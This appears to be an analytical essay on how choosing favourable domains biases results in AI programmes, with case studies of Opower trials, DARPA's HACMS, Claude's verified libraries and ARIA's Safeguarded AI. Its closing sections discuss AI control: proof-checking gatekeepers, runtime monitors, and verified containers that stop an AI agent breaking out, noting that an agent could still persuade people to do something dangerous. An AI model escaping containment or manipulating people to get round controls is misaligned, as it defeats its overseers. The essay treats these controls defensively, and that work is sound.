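An AI programme breaks the first condition if two domains look equally hard on paper and its researchers pick the one their software already handles better. It breaks the second if its rules exclude a whole kind of domain, as Prerau's criteria excluded tasks that need common sense. Adjusting the results for known differences can't correct for this exclusion, because the excluded kind has no results to adjust.

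The first condition is especially hard to meet for a programme with only one site, because the effect there must be the same as in the place the researchers want to know about. Allcott considers this rarely plausible. With many sites, the differences only have to average out, as they will if researchers pick a large number of sites at random. Most flagship programmes have had one to three domains, and none of those in the history of chess, expert systems or self-driving vehicles was chosen at random.

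### Allcott's study of home energy reports

Site selection bias is hard to measure because researchers need many good trials of the same programme. Allcott found them at Opower, a company that posts letters to households comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. By February 2013 Opower had started 111 randomised trials across the United States, covering 8.6 million households. In each trial, a randomly chosen group received no letters.

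Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average saving at the next 101. Conditions were unusually good for this because the samples were huge, the ten sites were spread around the country and the letters were much the same everywhere. For one prediction, he estimated how savings depended on features such as electric heating and house size, then applied these estimates to the later sites. For the other, he weighted the early households so that on average they resembled the later ones.

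Both predictions were too high. The letters reduced electricity use at the later sites by an average of 1.26%, while the predictions were 1.92% and 1.66%. The errors were 0.66 and 0.41 percentage points, or about a half and a third of the true effect. In a national programme, they would have overstated the first year's savings by $560–920 million. The first method did worse than assuming that the later sites would match the first ten, which had saved 1.67%. More of the later homes had electric heating, which was associated with larger savings at the early sites, so the adjustment raised the prediction even though the later sites saved less.

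Allcott identified several reasons why the early sites did better:

- Electricity companies in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more to the letters.
- Many companies started with their heaviest users, who had more electricity to save, and added other customers later.
- For-profit companies mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked, and their customers saved less.

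Only the choice of heavy users was a deliberate attempt to get larger effects. Opower's founders approached between 50 and 100 companies to find their first ten partners, when nobody knew where the letters would work best, so the bias didn't require anyone to pick sites likely to give good results. An AI programme could end up with a similar bias by working with whichever hospitals or grid operators respond, if the keenest partners also have the best data.

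Allcott's study is strong evidence that early results can mislead, but weaker evidence about why. The known differences between companies explain just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites. Allcott suspects unmeasured differences between the sites, but part of the decline could also come from a change over time that affected all of them.

An earlier experiment was even more misleading. Researchers hung comparisons of this kind on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, and the effects were three to six times larger than at Opower's first ten sites. Some of that difference may come from delivering the messages by hand.

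In a higher-stakes example from medicine, two large trials in the 1990s found that an operation to clear the main artery in the neck was fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. But the trials had accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Allcott cites a later study that found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs.

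Selection bias can also make a method look less effective than it is. Olsen (2022), in *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies*, cites an analysis of a federal reading programme in which the usual way of recruiting school districts would have understated the average effect. Recruiters tend to favour large, urban and disadvantaged districts, which are not necessarily the ones where a programme works best. *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations*, a study of British employment and welfare pilots, found that officials tended to choose districts with many clients. It rejected the idea that they favoured districts likely to boost the results. So a programme that picks its own domains doesn't necessarily exaggerate its success; that depends on whether the reasons for the choice are related to how well the method works.

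### Why more demonstrations may not help

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a programme has 100 target domains. In 20 easy ones its method succeeds in 80% of attempts, and in the other 80 it succeeds in 20%. The true average is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%.

If the programme demonstrates its method only in easy domains, it will report about 80%, which is 48 percentage points too high.

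More demonstrations of this kind make the wrong figure look more certain. After 25 attempts, the usual margin of error (two standard errors) is 16 points either way, so the programme would report a range of 64–96%. After 400 attempts, the margin is 4 points and the range is 76–84%. Neither range includes 32%.

Selection doesn't have to be this extreme. Suppose the programme is four times as likely to choose any given easy domain as any given hard one. There are four times as many hard domains, so half of its choices will be easy and it will report 50%. In general, if s is the success rate in a domain and p is the chance of choosing that domain for a demonstration, then

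bias = Cov(p, s) / E[p].

E[p] is the average of p over all target domains. Cov(p, s) is the covariance, which is positive if domains with a high chance of selection also tend to have high success rates. If p is the same everywhere, or varies for reasons unrelated to s, the covariance is zero and so is the bias. In this example, the formula gives a bias of 18 percentage points, the difference between 50% and 32%.

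Another formula gives the error for a particular set of choices, and shows why adding domains may not reduce it. It comes from Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, who used it to study surveys:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the number of target domains, n is the number chosen, σ is the standard deviation of the success rates (0.24 in the example), and ρ is the correlation between a domain's success rate and whether the programme chose it.

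| Easy domains chosen | ρ | √((N − n) / n) | σ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 4.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

Going from five domains to 20 more than halves the middle term, but it also more than doubles the correlation, because the sample now includes every easy domain and no hard ones. The error shrinks only when the programme runs out of easy domains and starts adding hard ones. Adding 20 hard domains lowers the average to 50%, and it reaches 32% only when all 100 domains are included. Allcott saw something similar at Opower. Averaging the sites in the order they started was clearly less accurate than averaging a random selection until only 10 to 30 sites were left.

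Bradley and colleagues measured this problem in surveys of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One survey, run through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week, but its estimate was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021. At its worst, it was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. Another survey had about 1,000 responses per round but recruited people much more carefully, and its estimate was off by about 4 points.

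A biased sample can also exaggerate progress. The Facebook survey's error grew from only a few points in January, so the survey overstated how quickly vaccination was spreading as well as how far it had spread. Suppose the hypothetical programme runs half of its demonstrations in easy domains one year and all of them in easy domains the next. Its reported success rate will rise from 50% to 80% even if nobody has improved the method.

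Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they choose datasets. To illustrate it, *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) introduces a deliberately bad method for comparing series of measurements, which throws away the first quarter of each series. It beat the standard method on all twenty datasets that the researchers reported, because they had picked those twenty to make it look good. Results on the whole collection showed that the method was useless. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) finds that selective choices can distort a forecasting model's apparent performance even as the number of datasets grows. A programme that tries its method privately in several domains and announces only the best one is doing much the same as picking datasets after seeing the results, which is worse than choosing a promising domain beforehand.

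Studying the demonstrations more closely cannot reveal the bias. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) points out that a trial can correctly measure the effect at its own sites without showing how different other places are. If a programme tests its method in 20 of 100 domains and succeeds 80% of the time, its results would be the same whether the method succeeded 80% or 20% of the time in the remaining domains.

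### Choosing domains for ease or value

Programmes usually consider more than tractability, and combining criteria can create a different error. Suppose that half of all target domains are easy and half are valuable, and that the two are independent, so a valuable domain is no more or less likely to be easy than any other. A hundred domains then divide like this:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable | 25 | 25 |
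| Low value | 25 | 25 |

Now suppose a programme accepts any domain that is easy, valuable or both, which leaves out only the 25 of the 100 domains that are hard and of low value. All the low-value domains it accepts are easy, since a low-value domain must be easy to qualify, but only half of the valuable ones are. With the same success rates as before (80% in easy domains and 20% in hard ones), the method succeeds 80% of the time in the accepted low-value domains and 50% of the time in the valuable ones. Across all 100 domains, the success rate is 50% whether a domain is valuable or not, but somebody who sees only the results from the 75 accepted domains could easily conclude that valuable problems are harder by nature.

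Statisticians call this collider bias, because two separate causes (here ease and value) affect whether something enters the sample. *Collider scope* (Munafò et al., 2017) illustrates it with two coins and a bell that rings if at least one coin lands heads. The coins don't affect each other, but if you hear the bell and see a tail on one coin, you know the other is a head.

They also found a possible real case of this bias in a British study of families. In the full study, a genetic score linked to smoking had no clear relationship with whether a mother had a degree. In a smaller group, selected because they had given DNA samples on several occasions, mothers with a higher score were more likely to have a degree. Smokers were less likely to be in this group and graduates more likely, which could produce such a link. The evidence is fairly weak because the smaller group's result was only just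 statistically significant.

The history of AI may contain a similar false pattern. Chess was tractable but had little practical use, while the Autonomous Land Vehicle would have been valuable but was very hard to build. Few funders will pay for work on a problem that is both hard and useless, so the record contains few such problems to compare with the vehicle. (Robot soccer, which its founders chose for its difficulty, is an exception.) Anyone who compares famous projects could therefore overestimate how much harder useful tasks are than useless ones.

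If a programme instead requires a domain to be both easy and valuable, it will choose only the 25 in the top left of the table. ARIA's 2024 call, which asked each domain to meet all of its criteria, was closer to this approach. The false link between value and difficulty disappears, because every chosen domain is both valuable and easy. But with no hard domains, the programme will learn nothing about them and will report 80% when the true average is 50%, which is a failure of external overlap.

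If the programme chose domains for value alone, it would get the right answer here. It would take 50 valuable domains, half of them easy, and report 50%. This works only if value and ease are independent, which real programmes can't assume. The most valuable problems may be the ones people have already failed to solve, and then choosing for value would make a method look worse than it is.

### Existence, rate and guarantee claims

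How much selection bias matters depends on what a programme claims. It does not weaken an existence claim, which is a claim that a method works in at least one domain. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 showed that a computer could beat the world chess champion in a match, even though researchers had chosen chess partly for its tractability. The easiest domain is a sensible place to look for a first success.

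Selective reporting can undermine the claim that a program works in at least one domain only if its success might have been luck. Suppose a useless program has a 5% chance of passing a short test in any domain. If researchers try it in 20 domains, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An announcement that mentions only the pass would then be weak evidence that the program works anywhere. Repeating the test in the same domain would show whether the pass was luck.

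Both calculations above concern rate claims, which are about how often a method works across the target domains. XCON was enough to support the existence claim that expert systems can save manufacturers money. It is poor evidence for the rate claim that most companies would save money with an expert system, because Digital's problem suited the method unusually well. People often move from an existence claim to a rate claim without noticing, especially when the demonstration is impressive.

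A guarantee claim is a claim that a method never fails under stated assumptions. If it rests on a proof, selecting a favourable domain does not weaken the claim itself. Suppose engineers prove that a firewall blocks every message of a forbidden type, provided the hardware works as its manufacturer describes. The proof is sound even if they chose the firewall because it was easy to verify.

Domain selection matters a great deal if the guarantee rests on tests, because a single failure refutes it and failures are rarest in easy domains. If a system fails once in 1,000 attempts in easy domains and once in ten in hard ones, its chance of passing 100 tests without a failure is about 90% in an easy domain and less than one in 30,000 in a hard one.

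A valid proof in one domain does not show how often researchers could produce such a proof in others. A programme that has verified a firewall might suggest that it could do the same for hospitals and power grids. To support this, it would need to show the share of those domains in which somebody has written an adequate specification and completed the proof. Estimates based on a few favourable domains will overstate this share, just as they overstate success rates.

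The assumptions of a proof raise a similar problem. A firewall's surroundings are mostly other code, so engineers can describe them fairly completely. Atkeson's team warned that a description of a walking robot's surroundings leaves out a lot. If a programme prefers domains whose surroundings are easy to describe, the assumptions of its proofs will probably hold more often there than in the domains it passed over.

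### Why starting with the easiest domains can be rational

Allcott doesn't argue that Opower or the electricity companies behaved badly. A company that can send only a limited number of letters, or doubts that they will work, gets the most for its money by starting with the customers likely to respond best.

The same holds for AI. In the first example, a programme that makes one attempt in each of 20 domains can expect 16 successes if it picks easy domains and about six if it picks at random. If those successes help patients or prevent blackouts, choosing at random would be strange. An easy first domain can also be a useful test, because a method that fails there probably isn't worth trying on harder ones.

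Using results from the easiest places to decide what to do everywhere else can lead to poor decisions. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) uses data from South Asia to compare ways of choosing where to run an experiment that will guide policy more widely. Policies based on the sites with the largest expected effects, or on randomly selected sites, did much worse than policies based on the most informative sites. The result for random selection suggests that avoiding favourable sites isn't enough to make an experiment informative.

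Site selection bias does not justify careless measurement, which can cause larger errors. When Allcott estimated Opower's effect at the first ten sites by comparing electricity use before and after the letters, without the randomised control groups, he got 2.92% instead of 1.67%. That error is about twice as large as the worst error from applying the early trials' results to later sites. A rigorous test in a favourable domain may be a better guide than a loose test in a typical one.

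### Where the analogy with site selection fails

Opower sent nearly the same letter everywhere, but AI researchers change their methods to suit the domain. A success rate of 80% in a flagship domain may therefore reflect years of adjustment as well as the domain's natural ease. If the method would have succeeded only 50% of the time without that work, then 30 of the 48 points of error in the first example come from the adjustment, and another domain might gain as much from the same amount of work. Comparing a tailored system in one domain with an untailored one in another doesn't separate the effect of tailoring from the difference in ease between the domains.

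Lessons from one domain can also improve the method in others. DeepMind's work on board games, for example, later helped it find faster ways of multiplying matrices. If lessons from the easy domains raised the success rate in the hard ones from 20% to 50%, the true average would rise from 32% to 56%. The original figure of 80% would then be too high by 24 percentage points instead of 48. Technology pull depends on this kind of improvement, so a calculation that treats success rates as fixed will be too pessimistic about a programme that achieves it. But a programme may not achieve it, as Martin Marietta's demonstrations show.

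The other difficulty is that nobody has a list of domains. Allcott could compare Opower's partners with all 882 large electricity companies in the United States, but it isn't clear whether medicine is one domain or hundreds. Splitting each of the 80 hard domains in the first example into two would bring the total to 180 and lower the true average from 32% to 27%, though nothing about the method or the world has changed. Weighting domains by their economic value or by the number of people who work in them would give other averages.

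One partial solution is to borrow a list made for another purpose, as Wang and colleagues did with an American government database of occupations. The benchmarks they studied covered 56.5% of their classification of work by domain but 85.4% of their classification by skill, because a single task can involve several skills that many jobs share. The same benchmarks can therefore look narrow or fairly broad depending on the classification. A list of existing jobs also leaves out anything that people don't yet do for a living, which might include some of the most important uses of AI.

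Even with an agreed list of domains, success is hard to compare across them. Every Opower trial measured the percentage of electricity saved, so the results can be averaged, but there is no obvious common unit for games won by a chess program and ore found by a mineral-exploration program. Researchers would have less need for an average if they knew why a method works, because they could then predict which domains would suit it. But Hooker (1995) complained in *Testing Heuristics* that competitive testing shows which algorithm is faster but not why, and flagship demonstrations often have the same weakness. For most real programmes, researchers can therefore argue about which way the bias probably runs, but they cannot calculate its size.

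## Which domains safety-by-design programmes have chosen

A safety-by-design programme tries to establish a system's safety while building it, instead of relying on tests of the finished product. Its flagship demonstration often includes a proof, which is valid even if the domain is a favourable one. But the proof covers only what someone has specified, and some domains are much easier to specify than others.

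### HACMS, a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS, set out to build vehicles that hackers could not take over. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues) says the programme focused on vehicles because they are complex, safety-critical and important to both soldiers and civilians. Vehicles were also plainly vulnerable. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers took over all the software in a car without touching it, in one case with a doctored song that ran the researchers' code when played on the car's CD player.

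DARPA chose vehicles for that reason, but it funded HACMS partly because the method already looked tractable. Fisher and her co-authors, who managed the programme, write that two earlier pieces of verified software were "crucial" to the decision to fund it. One was CompCert, a compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions. The other was seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the machine.

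seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof of correctness has about 480,000. Its developers spent two person-years designing and writing it, 11 more proving it correct and another nine improving their proof tools. At that price nobody was going to verify all the software on a helicopter, so the HACMS researchers looked for ways to protect a large system with a small verified part.

The researchers worked on vehicles in pairs. The aircraft were an open-source quadcopter, which every researcher could take apart, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. Only people connected with Boeing had access to the helicopter. The researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, then Boeing's engineers applied them to the helicopter with some help. This was a modest test of whether the tools would transfer to new users and an existing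 system, because most of those engineers were not specialists in proof and the helicopter already had its own software.

#### How seL4 contains an attack

On an ordinary quadcopter, a hacker who breaks into the camera can often reach everything else. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes attackers who got in this way, overwrote the encryption keys that protected the pilot's commands and flew the craft back to their own base. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains how the HACMS version prevents this:

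1. The camera software runs on ordinary Linux in a partition of its own. The engineers assume that attackers will break into it.
2. A different partition holds the keys and checks that each command really comes from the ground station.
3. Only that partition can pass commands to the computer that flies the quadcopter.
4. The proofs about seL4 show that no partition can read or change another's data unless the configuration allows it.

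The engineers therefore didn't have to prove anything about Linux, which has far too much code for the methods of the time.

The team proved three properties of the whole system for the first HACMS version of the quadcopter, which did not yet use seL4. Its software never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, which rules out many common attacks. It ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and it eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it.

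#### What the attackers were allowed to do

DARPA hired professional hackers as a "Red Team" and, at the start of the programme, gave them six weeks with the vehicles, documentation and source code. The hackers came back after each phase of the work.

| Stage | Attackers' advantages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before HACMS | Documentation and source code | Took over the quadcopter in flight and compromised the helicopter within an hour |
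| Phase 1 | The same, for remote attacks | Found no way into the quadcopter |
| Phase 2 | The same, plus full control of the Linux partition | Destroyed the camera application but could not disrupt the flight |
| Phase 3 | Malware on a USB device and in the helicopter's camera software | Compromised some subsystems but could not affect safe flight |

In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the Red Team called the vehicles resilient "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems". The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

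This is stronger evidence than most flagship demonstrations provide. The attackers knew more about the vehicles than a real enemy would, and they had already broken into the original versions, so they probably didn't fail later for lack of skill. The proofs were meant to show that no break-in was possible, which six weeks without one can't establish.

### What lay outside the HACMS proofs

Much of the software on the vehicles was unverified. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system with no proof of correctness, because its hardware required it. The team accepted this because the mission computer, which ran seL4, stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The networking software was also unverified. The proofs about seL4 were very thorough, but the argument from them to the security of the whole aircraft remained informal.

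The programme also excluded some attacks. It assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access, although the last phase simulated a disloyal maintenance worker. It excluded radio jamming because no software can prevent it. The seL4 proofs also did not cover timing channels, which let an attacker learn secrets by measuring how long computations take.

The HACMS specification mostly avoided the physics of flight. The team required commands to be well formed and to come from an authorised user, but assumed that such a user could order anything, including a crash. In the last phase, the engineers added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a set area. The proof covers the monitor's software, but whether the helicopter stays inside also depends on the wind and on accurate position readings. Although HACMS chose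 a physical vehicle, it mainly solved a software problem, so its results are good evidence about hacking but weak evidence about safe flying.

CompCert shows how much it can matter which parts of a compiler a proof covers. In 2011 researchers who tested C compilers with random programs reported 325 bugs, a few of them in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in a part of the compiler that its developer hadn't verified and in its description of the hardware. The proof relied on both being correct. In about six years of processor time, the tests found no such errors in the part that the proof covered.

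HACMS researchers later studied whether their tools would suit other military systems, including ground robots, satellites and ships' control systems. Each study produced a report, but only some produced a working example. DARPA says that the tools have since spread to parts of the US government and to defence and commercial companies.

The approach works best where keeping components apart is enough to secure the property that matters. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* warns of diminishing returns where the property depends on many trusted components or very large ones. For example, seL4 can stop a car's music player from interfering with its brakes, but it can't ensure that the car's neural network recognises a pedestrian.

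### The 123 libraries that Claude verified

Proofs have become much easier to produce since HACMS. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic did the work with the company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), about 375 times as many as seL4's.

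All 123 libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program enormous numbers of strange inputs to see if it crashes. Each fuzz test needs an entry point, a short program that passes the inputs to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved these programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of their own checks. Testing cannot cover all the possible inputs of that size, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

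Choosing OSS-Fuzz determined which property would be proved as well as which libraries would be covered. "It doesn't crash" means the same thing for every library, and the entry points already existed, so nobody had to write 123 separate specifications. This probably made such a large project possible, but it also limits what the proofs establish. A library for displaying photographs could turn every picture upside down and still satisfy the specification, whereas seL4's proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do. This difference makes the two proofs hard to compare by length.

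A list that Google compiled for its own purposes is less open to cherry-picking than one that Anthropic might have drawn up. But OSS-Fuzz covers many more projects than 123, so the result is better evidence that Claude can verify some libraries than of how often it succeeds. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many libraries Claude attempted and why it failed on the others. The proofs also cover programs that do one thing at a time, and those that do several things at once are much harder to verify. The proofs assume a particular model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor that few laptops use. The same library compiled for another processor could behave differently.

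Even so, the project makes verifying existing code look more tractable. Fisher and colleagues had advised against it because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. Claude verified existing libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found, on a scale that would have been impractical for human specialists.

### ARIA's original gatekeeper

The British agency ARIA started its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme with a broader aim than secure software. It wanted people to be able to use a powerful AI system in places like power grids without having to trust it. To do this, it proposed a gatekeeper, which would need three things:

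- a world model, meaning a mathematical description of the grid and its surroundings
- a specification of what must or must not happen, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout
- a proof that the AI's plan meets the specification in the world model.

A small, trusted program would check the proof before the plan took effect. In ARIA's later description, a monitor also watches the system as it runs, and a backup controller can take over.

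One kind of proof on ARIA's list uses a supermartingale, a risk score that never rises on average. Suppose a hypothetical grid has a fuel reserve of r units. Under the AI's plan, the reserve rises by one unit a day with probability 2/3 and falls by one with probability 1/3. If it reaches zero, there is a blackout. The AI offers the risk score V(r) = (1/2)^r, and the checker confirms two facts about it:

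1. When the reserve is empty, V = 1.
2. Tomorrow's expected score is no higher than today's, since 2/3 × (1/2)^(r+1) + 1/3 × (1/2)^(r−1) = (1/2)^r.

If a score is never negative and never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. So if the grid starts with 10 units, the chance of a blackout is at most (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%, however long the plan runs. Finding a suitable score can be very hard, but checking one takes a line of algebra, so the grid's operator doesn't need to trust the AI that found it.

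The operator has to trust the world model. If the reserve actually rises only half the time, it is certain to run out eventually, even though the proof is correct.

### The seven criteria of 2024

In its applications call of August 2024, ARIA set out to rebut the view that safety guarantees add nothing to the economic value of AI. One convincing success would be enough, so ARIA had good reason to look for favourable domains. It listed seven criteria that a suitable domain would probably meet.

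| Criterion | What it screens out |
|---|---|
| Scalability: the problem comes in simple and complex versions | One-off problems with no easier version to start on |
| Known in principle: the main difficulty is not unsolved science | Fields where experts lack an agreed model or can't measure enough |
| Predictable in principle: small differences at the start don't swamp the outcome | Chaotic systems |
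| Need for high trust: unreliability is what holds AI back | Tasks where people already use AI happily |
| No bias in the data, or a plan to deal with it | Fields whose records would teach an AI to repeat past unfairness |
| Large-scale relevance: success would be worth billions of pounds in total | Niche problems |
| Existing baseline: somebody already handles the task somehow | New tasks with nothing to compare against |

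The criteria "known in principle" and "predictable in principle" matter most because they determine whether anyone can write a world model. The first criterion would exclude a system that advises people on their beliefs or relationships, since psychologists have no agreed model that predicts how months of such advice will change a person.

The second excludes some systems that scientists understand well. If a forecast starts from a measurement that is wrong by one millimetre, and the error doubles every day, the forecast will be wrong by about a kilometre after 20 days. A proof based on that forecast would have to allow for so many possible outcomes that it would guarantee almost nothing.

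These two criteria make domain selection bias likely, because they favour domains where the gatekeeper should work well and exclude many of the situations in which people worry most about general AI. The need for high trust has the opposite effect, because it directs the programme to places where existing AI has struggled. In 1983 DARPA also wanted difficult applications for Strategic Computing, but it hoped they would force researchers to make new discoveries, whereas ARIA wanted difficulty that came from size and complexity.

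ARIA's examples fit its criteria only loosely. The examples included weather prediction, although weather is the standard example of a chaotic system, and planning research and development, where unsolved science is hard to avoid. ARIA was still exploring these ideas, and weather can be predictable enough over short periods. But the examples show that applying the criteria took a lot of judgement.

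The choice of domain would have affected researchers who never worked in that domain. ARIA planned to use the application teams' specifications as benchmarks for the whole programme, and it started those teams early so that their needs could shape everyone else's tools. Some of the programme's mathematics still suits the original domains. Of the 22 theory projects that ARIA listed in June 2026, eight have titles that refer to probability or random processes. This mathematics is essential for a grid, where weather and demand are uncertain, but much less important for a firewall.

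ARIA left out verified software because it considered the field too obviously feasible, even though it thought the field highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper. A software specification already implies most of the world model needed, so engineers could skip the hardest step.

### From power grids to firewalls

The programme began to change in November 2025, when it was about to award £18 million to a single organisation to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities ARIA planned to pay for would probably arrive without its funding. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win, and ARIA ended the competition when a colleague suggested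 stopping immediately.

ARIA describes the machine-learning area as "cancelled". It moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

Dalrymple also suggested a new demonstration, a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Progress is quicker to see in information technology, which mattered if AI was going to change society sooner than expected. Dalrymple cited HACMS as proof that verified software could be secure. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. This may have made the field more attractive to ARIA, but the agency's published reasons don't depend on her appointment.

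Over the following months ARIA also moved its applications area, which it calls "repurposed", to cybersecurity. Its stated reasons have more to do with politics and the spread of AI than with the first teams' results. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying powerful AI than a general chat service. That plan assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, and ARIA concluded that this was wrong. The May 2026 thesis adds that the world had become less likely to agree in time on gatekeepers for powerful AI. If attackers will have such AI anyway, it makes sense to strengthen the systems they might attack.

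ARIA therefore dropped the planned second phase for cyber-physical domains, in which software controls physical processes. The first-phase teams could finish their projects, and a few might receive extensions. The programme moved from domains that need an elaborate world model to one that mostly doesn't, before anyone had tested the original gatekeeper in a full demonstration, though ARIA has not said that grids or railways proved too hard.

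ARIA's 2026 thesis does not necessarily set a lower standard for value than its 2024 call. The call set the standard at billions of pounds in total, while the thesis sets it at hundreds of millions per year. A domain worth £300 million a year would be worth £3 billion over a decade, so it could meet both standards.

### The cybersecurity call

ARIA's call of May 2026 explains why security is easier to specify than most domains. ARIA defines "pure cyber" as attacks that work by sending bits through wires. Such an attack succeeds when the attacker finds an input that makes a system do something its designers didn't intend. If engineers can describe all the acceptable behaviour and prove that the system never departs from it, no such input exists.

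This definition leaves out attackers who trick an employee, exploit a badly configured system, tamper with a supplier's products or measure a chip's physical emissions. Pure cyber was chosen for its clear boundaries, but most of the damage apparently comes from outside them. By the estimates ARIA uses, pure cyber accounts for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Preventing those attacks would still be very valuable, and ARIA argues that it would free defenders to concentrate on the rest.

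ARIA wants teams to verify components that many other systems rely on. One example is SSH, which administrators use to control servers remotely. A team might start with the code that handles logins and messages from unknown users, then work up to a complete replacement for existing SSH servers. ARIA calls such a sequence a "tractability ladder", because each step should be useful on its own and make the next one easier.

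The work runs in eight-week cycles. Teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, then a central attacking team spends a week trying to break it. In the last week, the builders study the attackers' report and agree their next target with ARIA. The HACMS attackers had six weeks with the finished vehicles, whereas ARIA's get one week and may have to attack several teams' systems at once. But ARIA's attackers can watch the work from the start and use AI, so it is hard to say which test is tougher.

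ARIA argues that it can go beyond HACMS because of AI's ability to find proofs. It cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, for which off-the-shelf models had to write programs and prove them correct. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, but only 27% of those in Lean. The tasks may not have been equally hard, but a programme that demonstrated its method only in Dafny would have looked three times as successful as one that used Lean.

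By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In December it was still accepting applications, which it reviewed every quarter.

The 123 libraries make the choice of cybersecurity harder to justify on one point. ARIA wants its programmes to achieve things "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention", yet Anthropic published its results only five months after the call opened. ARIA's reason for leaving out verified software in 2024 now looks stronger. But many of ARIA's targets need much richer specifications than "it doesn't crash". For one suggested target, a team would have to prove that only authorised devices can join a private network, and that a device is locked out once its access ends.

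### Does a verified firewall tell us anything about general AI?

A sceptic can accept every result so far and still doubt that we can learn much from them about making general AI safe. Proofs need a world model and a specification, which for a firewall are both mostly about code. For an AI assistant that advises millions of people about their health, money and politics, the world model would have to predict how those people respond, and the specification would have to define harm. Advice to leave a job might ruin one person and rescue another. A verified firewall shows that engineers can find a proof once they have a world model and a specification, but for general AI the hard part is writing them, and verifying more firewalls wouldn't help with that.

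Supporters have several replies. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose first author is Dalrymple, argues that if AI systems become at least as critical as critical infrastructure, they should meet safety standards at least as strict as the high ones that already apply there. Above some level of risk, developers should have to show that their systems meet those standards. On this view, being unable to specify what a powerful system must not do is a reason to hold it back. The principle is reasonable, but it doesn't show that guarantees for general AI are achievable. The paper also argues that research could plausibly deliver such guarantees without making AI uncompetitive. HACMS and the 123 libraries support this claim for software, but they provide much less support for it in other domains.

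Another reply is that a world model doesn't have to be exact. ARIA's theorists are working on models that include ranges of possibilities, so that a proof has to hold for the worst case. For example, the operator of the grid with 10 units of fuel might know only that the reserve rises on 60–70% of days. The score V(r) = (2/3)^r never rises on average anywhere in that range, so the chance of a blackout is at most (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%. This guarantee is much weaker than 0.1%, but it accounts for what the operator doesn't know. If the range stretched down to 50%, there would be no useful guarantee. The approach therefore works when the uncertainty has known limits, but nobody knows what limits to set on an AI adviser's effect on an election.

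A monitor can also compare what happens with what the world model predicted, and switch to a backup if the two differ. This helps most when there is a safe fallback and the problem shows up quickly, as when a helicopter starts to behave oddly and can land. An AI adviser can stop giving advice, but people may have been acting on it for months before the problem is detected.

The best reply, I think most supporters would agree, is the gatekeeper itself.

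A general AI system need not be proven safe, or even be predictable, provided that nothing it proposes takes effect until a checker has accepted a proof that the proposal is safe. Engineers then have to specify one domain at a time, such as a grid or a supply chain, rather than the whole world. However, this protects people only where somebody has installed such a gatekeeper, and ARIA itself no longer expects the world to agree on using them in time.

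A related approach, based on HACMS, is to verify the container instead of its contents. In HACMS, seL4 confined hackers who had full control of the Linux partition. A verified container might similarly stop an AI agent from breaking out of its computer, whatever the agent was trying to do. That would be valuable, and it wouldn't require a definition of harm. But an agent is useful only if it can communicate with people, and a container can't stop it from persuading one of them to do something dangerous.

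Finally, AI may help to write the specifications. According to the May 2026 thesis, people would still have to check these carefully, because once machines handle the proofs, most of what can go wrong is in the specifications and assumptions. Some disagreements are not technical. For example, two towns on the same grid may disagree about which should lose power first. ARIA is also funding research into how the people affected could settle such questions.

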